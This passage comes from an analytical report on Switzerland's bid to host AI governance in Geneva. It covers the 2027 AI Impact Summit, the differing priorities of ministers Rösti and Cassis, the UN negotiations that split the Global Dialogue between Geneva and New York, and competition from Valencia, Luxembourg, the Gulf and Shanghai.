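The government also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates preparations, helps shape the programme, recruits prominent participants and encourages initiatives that could outlast the event. Rösti's department leads the administrative work, in cooperation with Cassis's and Parmelin's. Gianotti brings a scientific reputation and experience of running an organisation with many member states. However, she carries out aims the government has set and cannot commit Switzerland or anyone else to rules.

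Those aims have shifted since the bid began. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, Parmelin said in New Delhi that the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, and urged smaller countries to organise so that a few powers would not control AI governance. In Bern on 15 September, Rösti said the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he assigned innovation mainly to business and research, and trust to the state. A summit can pursue both goals, but promoting Swiss companies would add little to Cassis's case.

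In a consultation in spring 2026, two Swiss groups held a roundtable, which ambassadors from Rösti's and Cassis's departments helped to moderate, and collected 55 written submissions. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted things that people could use afterwards, such as audit templates and pilot projects. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) concluded that the summit should not become "a universal treaty process". One of the contributors' two clearest concerns was AI in security, humanitarian law and human rights, including autonomous weapons, although they were not a representative sample. The government's two priorities could cover this subject but do not mention it.

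### Rösti's "minimal" rules and Cassis's warning

On 8 July 2026, just after the first Global Dialogue, Rösti told reporters in Geneva that Switzerland wanted "minimal" international governance of AI. He said it was up to the UN to present such rules and that nobody should overdo them. He also wanted the industry to have a system that certifies companies for good practice, and did not want the summit's final message to concentrate on the threats from AI, according to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026). Cassis, by contrast, has warned that technologies people fail to govern "will govern us".

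The two positions are compatible on how much to regulate. Cassis, with his "focused multilateralism", also favours a few narrow agreements, and Rösti accepts that some questions about AI are too large for one country. A short list of binding international limits, for example on weapons, could satisfy both ministers.

Cassis and Rösti disagree about what the rules are for. Cassis is concerned first with AI's dangers, while Rösti emphasises its opportunities and does not want rules to hold them back. Certification might improve how companies test and sell their products, but it would not stop an army from letting a machine choose its targets. If Cassis is right about "political lag", a summit that plays down threats would fail to address the reason for holding it in Geneva.

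So far this is a difference of emphasis between two departments with different jobs. It would become a conflict if governments had to negotiate a final text in June 2027, because Switzerland would have to decide how much to say about military AI and other risks. Rösti's department leads the preparations, but Cassis should be president by then.

The guest list is a more practical problem, because meaningful rules would need the agreement of the United States and China, and neither has hosted a summit in the series. In July, Rösti planned to invite the leaders of the previous host countries and their neighbours, and hoped that other states would send their AI ministers. He said that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI capacity, and acknowledged that Switzerland has little influence compared with them.

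### No formal offer to a permanent AI body

As of December 2026, Switzerland does not appear to have formally offered to host a permanent AI body. Its bids have been for events. The nearest it has come to attracting an institution is the Geneva branch of the UN technology envoy's office, which opened between 2020 and 2024 and is now part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

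The Swiss can make a formal offer when they want to. In 2026 they bid for the secretariat of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, a new UN-backed body meant to do for pollution what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. They announced the bid at the opening of the panel's first meeting, in Geneva, and attached sums to it, as Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body* reported:

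- 500,000 francs a year towards the panel's costs
- 1 million francs to start its work
- 50,000 francs a year for offices, at least until 2029
- a single payment of 10,000 francs per employee

If the yearly contributions run from 2026 to 2029, the offer comes to about 3.2 million francs, excluding payments for staff. Kenya, where the UN Environment Programme is based, was competing for the secretariat. The Swiss argued that scientific findings could pass quickly into policy because Geneva already houses the secretariats of the main treaties on hazardous chemicals, waste and mercury. That is a more specific argument for proximity than Cassis has made for AI.

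Timing explains only part of the contrast. When the Swiss Federal Council wrote its dispatch in June 2025, the General Assembly had not yet created the Scientific Panel on AI, but states had agreed on the idea nine months earlier. The Council also said it would like to host the secretariat of a future plastics treaty, which did not exist yet either, but it named no AI body. Cost was not an obvious obstacle, since the host-state budget contains 4.3 million francs to help new organisations settle in Switzerland.

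A better explanation is that Switzerland had less to bid for with the AI panel. The chemicals panel needed a home for a new secretariat, whereas ODET, an existing UN office, took on coordinating the AI panel's secretariat. Switzerland could still have offered to pay for part of that work in Geneva.

Swiss officials also doubt that AI needs a central institution. Ambassador Thomas Schneider, who handles international relations at the Federal Office of Communications, said in New Delhi that AI was too broad for any single institution or instrument. He compared it to engines, whose different uses fall under thousands of separate technical, legal and social norms. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he said Switzerland would be a facilitator and would build on existing forums. In *Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, the think tank foraus has proposed a similar role for Geneva, which would bring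 regulators and experts together and supply knowledge for enforcing technology laws made by others.

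## The case for New York and other cities

No diplomat or UN official in New York appears to have answered Cassis in public. He gave them little to respond to, because in his main speeches on technology he did not ask the UN to base its AI bodies in Geneva. The case for New York has to be inferred from how governments negotiated the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue there in 2025, and from where the UN then placed the work.

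### New York's advantages

The General Assembly, the only UN body that gives all 193 member states an equal vote on almost any subject, meets in New York. Governments also negotiated the Global Digital Compact in New York, in talks led by the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors, and adopted it there on 22 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*.

The UN General Assembly controls the two AI bodies it created, the Panel and the Dialogue, and would keep that control even if every Dialogue met in Geneva. Under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly appoints the Panel's members for three-year terms and hears from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year. The Assembly's president chooses the co-chairs of every Dialogue. At its 2027 review of the Compact, the Assembly may decide whether the two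 bodies continue on the same terms.

Every UN member state has a mission in New York, while ten have none in Geneva. The gap is small, but it matters because the UN's advantage over the government AI summits is that it includes every country, and small states care most about that. Mark Lyall Grant, a former British ambassador to the UN, argued this at a 2025 debate on Geneva's future at Chatham House, a London think tank. He said that more than 75 countries have fewer than five million people, and that they value the UN because each of them has the same vote as India.

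The breadth of AI governance also favours New York. AI affects economies, elections and security, and ambassadors to the General Assembly can bargain across all three, whereas each Geneva agency deals with its own field.

### How governments chose the venues

Developing countries raised the question of location at the start. In January 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), which negotiates for them at the UN, said in a joint statement with China that inclusivity and an intergovernmental focus should inform where the Dialogue met. In March the Group of 77 added that the governments' part of a yearly Dialogue should not move each year, because this could make it harder for developing countries to take part. The group named no city, but its argument suits New York slightly better because every developing country already has diplomats there. A permanent Geneva session would also have met the concern.

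The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who led the negotiation, at first left open where to hold the Dialogue. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed holding it alongside existing UN meetings, "including in New York and Geneva". The ambassadors' first full draft, of 19 March, put the opening session in New York in September 2025 and the second in Geneva in 2026, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks.

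In Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven NGOs and three individual experts called the choice of New York "deeply concerning", citing the geopolitical context and the risks for civil society groups from developing countries. They asked for "more inclusive and safe venues such as Geneva". They did not list the risks, but US entry rules were probably among them. Their objection is one of the few direct arguments for Geneva from the negotiation, and it concerns who can attend rather than the expertise that Cassis emphasises.

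The next draft, of 15 May, moved the first session to Geneva in 2026. The NGOs may have helped bring this about, though a September 2025 meeting was also becoming hard to organise in time. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the draft would also have created a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly to choose where each later session would meet. In years when the Dialogue met in New York, but not when it met in Geneva, its co-chairs would have prepared a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt.

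In June, governments dropped the Plenary and fixed only the first two venues, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Three weeks later they added a rule that the Dialogue would alternate between the two cities, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Group of 77 therefore did not get the fixed location it wanted.

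The plan for an agreed text survived in a weaker form. The June draft provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the July draft reduced it to a declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. These will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact. The task is modest, but it is the only one in the resolution that requires governments to agree on the substance of AI governance. Because it falls to the co-chairs of the New York session, New York has the more political role in the first round, although the two cities take equal turns as hosts.

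### Who does what, and where

| Function | City | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and renewing the mandates | New York | General Assembly |
| Coordinating UN work on digital technology | New York, with a branch in Geneva | ODET |
| Coordinating support for the Scientific Panel | New York | ODET, with ITU and UNESCO staff |
| Joint secretariat of the Global Dialogue | Geneva, Paris and New York | ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's office |
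| Co-chairing the 2026 Dialogue | New York | Ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia |
| Hosting the first session, 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | Over 3,000 participants |
| Co-chairing the 2027 Dialogue | New York | Ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea |
| Hosting the second session, 3–4 May 2027 | New York | Alongside a UN forum on science and technology |

Geneva's share is the first session and the ITU's part in the secretariat, which was substantial in 2026. The Group of 77 (2026) thanked a secretariat "led by UNESCO and ITU", with the two New York offices in support. But even for the Geneva session, both co-chairs, who set the topics and wrote the summary, were ambassadors to the UN in New York.

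The ITU and Switzerland organised a consultation in Geneva before the session, where the EU's delegate said that interaction between Geneva and New York was key to success. According to the European Union's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the delegate declined to repeat the EU's detailed requests about the structure of the meeting because governments had recently discussed them in New York, where the EU would also submit its written contribution.

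In *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025), three graduate students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, expected ODET's staff and importance to centre on New York. They concluded that Geneva kept its moral legitimacy but was losing strategic centrality, and named New York and Riyadh as newer centres. They interviewed only three experts, so this is informed opinion, but the distribution of work since then supports what they said about New York.

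### What the Geneva session produced

The first Dialogue drew 1,532 written submissions and had 12 official sessions and 59 side events, according to the United Nations. In their summary, the co-chairs stressed that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits.

At the meeting, the Secretary-General announced a pledge on child safety and a network through which countries can help each other build AI skills. He also pressed for a global fund for AI and an initiative on transparency about its environmental effects, but the meeting set up neither. A UN "Partnerships Hub" displayed more than 350 voluntary commitments and projects. The hub had opened in May, so not all of them resulted from the meeting.

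Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia told eTrade for all that he had hoped for a "Dialogue of the dialogues" that would bring scattered discussions together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats this as the session's most useful idea. Countries outside the US-China rivalry could agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and common ways to report incidents, so that a company would not have to prove its safety separately under each set of rules. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum version by 2027. The think tank does not expect the process to bind either the United States or China.

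It also proposes that ODET lead the follow-up, because the office can coordinate across the UN, and that the meetings take place alongside AI for Good, which would provide an existing audience and save money. ODET would then direct the work from New York while the conference took place in Geneva, much as in 2026.

The New York session will test how much the city's political authority helps governments reach agreement. Agreement on common understandings would be a result that Geneva's format did not allow. If governments cannot agree, having every mission and the General Assembly close by will have made less difference than New York's supporters would expect.

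### Valencia, Luxembourg, the Gulf and Shanghai

Geneva has also lost digital work to cities with no comparable diplomatic role. Kohler and Zahn described two cases in *Closing the Digital Geneva Gap* (2022).

The UN International Computing Centre, which supplies UN agencies with software, cloud services and cybersecurity, started in Geneva in 1971 and kept its headquarters there. It opened an office in Valencia in 2012, and ten years later that office was by far its largest. Spain was willing to share the cost, though it had no strategy for attracting UN digital work. Because the centre provides services and does not make rules, Geneva lost jobs and technical skill but not influence over governance. Still, the case shows that an organisation can keep its headquarters in Geneva while growing mostly elsewhere.

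Luxembourg won the "delegation for cyberspace" of the ICRC, which receives more money from the Swiss foreign ministry than any other organisation. Kohler and Zahn thought the main reason was Luxembourg's willingness to set up "data embassies", parts of a data centre that are exempt from local jurisdiction. Such protection could matter more than a subsidy to an organisation that holds records on prisoners and missing people. One of the two had asked the Swiss foreign ministry about data embassies in 2020 and was told that the idea was interesting and technically feasible but would need "political will".

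The Gulf states compete mainly with money. In 2025 Qatar sent 40 senior officials to Geneva to offer UN agencies a new humanitarian campus in Doha, tax incentives and several years of funding to cover moving costs, according to the Club diplomatique de Genève's *Réinventer le multilatéralisme* (2025). The offer concerned humanitarian work, but Qatar could make a similar one for AI. The United Arab Emirates will host the government AI summit in 2028, the year after Geneva does.

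China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. By August 2026, Chatham House was treating it as an existing grouping, comparable to the US-led Pax Silica, with which the UN process could not compete. Spain and Luxembourg attracted parts of existing organisations, whereas China wants to build a new one around its own technology and partners. It could offer members access to AI systems, which Switzerland cannot do on any scale. But the United States is unlikely to accept rules from a Chinese-led organisation based in Shanghai. If the two powers ever want to negotiate limits on AI, they will need to meet somewhere else, which is probably the best argument for Geneva that any of its rivals provides.

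### Doubts within Switzerland

Kohler and Zahn, writing for foraus, supported the aim of making Geneva a capital of digital governance but complained that political support did not match it. They also found it unclear how GESDA's forecasts would reach the people who make rules. The government has since partly addressed the first concern with its 2025 funding package, though only a twentieth of that money is for new technologies. It partly addressed the second by using GESDA's work at the Security Council in 2024.

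Events have made their criticism look stronger in one respect. In 2019 they proposed an "IPCC for AI", a body that would assess AI research as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science. The UN created a similar body in 2025. Switzerland had heard the idea early from its own experts, but does not appear to have bid for any part of the new panel's secretariat.

In July 2024, a panel at the Geneva Press Club discussed whether Switzerland was losing its lead in digital governance. Digital Watch's *Experts Debate Switzerland’s Future as a Digital Governance Leader* (2024) includes an automatic transcript. Grégoire Barbey, a journalist at Le Temps, had found that NGOs were short of money and that the Internet Society, a large non-profit, had closed its Geneva office to save money. He saw a paradox between Switzerland's wish to be a major centre and the resources it gave the offices responsible.

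Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications largely agreed about the means. He named New York, Dutch cities and the Gulf states as competitors, and said the Gulf states had far more resources than Switzerland. When Switzerland hosted the first part of the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003, the government asked parliament for 10 million francs but needed more than 20 million. He said a small country could not do that every year. But he doubted that cost was Geneva's main problem, since living within ten minutes of an international headquarters in New York, Paris or Dubai is also expensive. He added that new projects need less extra money in Geneva because so much is already there. This is a better argument for concentration than the general praise of expertise in Cassis's speeches, because someone could check it by comparing what similar projects cost in different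 cities.

An audience member who had worked at the UN asked whether the debate was moving to New York. Schneider replied that it was natural for New York to discuss a technology that now affects geopolitics and security, but he did not think it could "actually do things in the field". He was right in so far as standards and technical projects remain with agencies such as the ITU. He also attributed some of New York's activity to a Secretary-General who wanted to leave a legacy, but that argument looks weaker now. António Guterres's term ends in December 2026, but his successor cannot abolish the Panel and the Dialogue because they have a mandate from the General Assembly. Chatham House warns, however, that they could become a lower priority.

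Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the Geneva Internet Platform, defended the city's relevance with a 600-page list of its working groups, committees and standards bodies in the digital field. But he also reported that his staff had examined about 122 million links on the websites of Geneva's international institutions and found that only 0.48% led to another Geneva institution. If organisations a short walk apart rarely use each other's work, having them in one city is less useful than its supporters think. Web links are a crude measure of cooperation because they miss meetings and phone calls, and Kurbalija himself called the result only indicative, but there have been few other attempts to measure cooperation in Geneva.

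His remedy was to bring in more NGOs and universities from developing countries, which tend to fly in for a meeting and leave the next day. Francesca Bosco of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva NGO, wanted long-term planning instead of one-off projects. She said her organisation had needed almost four years to establish itself properly in the city.

foraus returned to the subject in 2025 with a different concern, that Geneva's experts do not meet the officials who enforce technology law. It gave the example of the World Health Assembly, where a side event discussed how online platforms affect teenagers' mental health. Most of those attending were health specialists with little or no power over platforms. The think tank's answer was to invite regulators from the United States, the EU and elsewhere, starting with the 2027 AI summit, and to work on questions where their positions already converge.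 That is practical, and it does not require anyone to move an institution. It does depend on regulators seeing a benefit in the trip. foraus also urged Switzerland to adopt rules of its own, after the government postponed its draft law on online platforms in April 2025, probably to avoid annoying Washington during trade talks. A host that hesitates to regulate at home has a harder time persuading others to discuss regulation there.

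### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of Geneva think that expertise should decide the venue. The Club diplomatique calls New York the restaurant and Geneva the kitchen, and proposes moving the UN's headquarters to Geneva, an idea it admits may seem utopian. The case for New York rests on authority, since only governments can commit themselves, and they do so through ambassadors with instructions from their capitals. Whether expertise or authority matters more depends on the task. Writing an AI safety standard requires engineers who know how to test a system, while deciding which risks deserve international limits requires states willing to accept those limits. The UN has mostly followed this distinction, except that it chose New York as the place to coordinate its scientific work.

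They also differ on whether the world needs a single hub. At the Chatham House debate, Alberto Groff, deputy head of the Swiss embassy in London, said that "Not everything has to take place in Geneva" and named New York, Vienna and Addis Ababa as places for important political discussions. His position is more modest than some of Cassis's phrases suggest. Spreading the work has drawbacks, however. At a discussion of the Global Digital Compact, participants complained that the growing number of UN bodies and events on digital technology caused confusion and inefficiency, according to Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process*. Large countries can staff every meeting and small ones cannot, so a single hub would help the states with the least influence over AI. Those states would benefit whether the hub was in Geneva or New York, provided they had a mission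 there.

Lyall Grant thought money would settle most decisions about relocation, whatever a city's merits. He also thought that hosting brings prestige and income but little influence, and pointed out that Kenya has a major UN centre in Nairobi and is no more powerful for it. If he is right, Switzerland could win the bidding and still have little say over the rules for AI.

The UN relies on others to pay for much of its work on AI. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, including to travel costs. The UN lists two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry among those who helped delegates from developing countries attend the Geneva session. Switzerland is not on the list. The canton and private donors in Geneva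 have put 50 million francs into a foundation to help international organisations and NGOs there adapt. That money may keep institutions in the city, but it does less to help governments that cannot afford to send delegates to their meetings.
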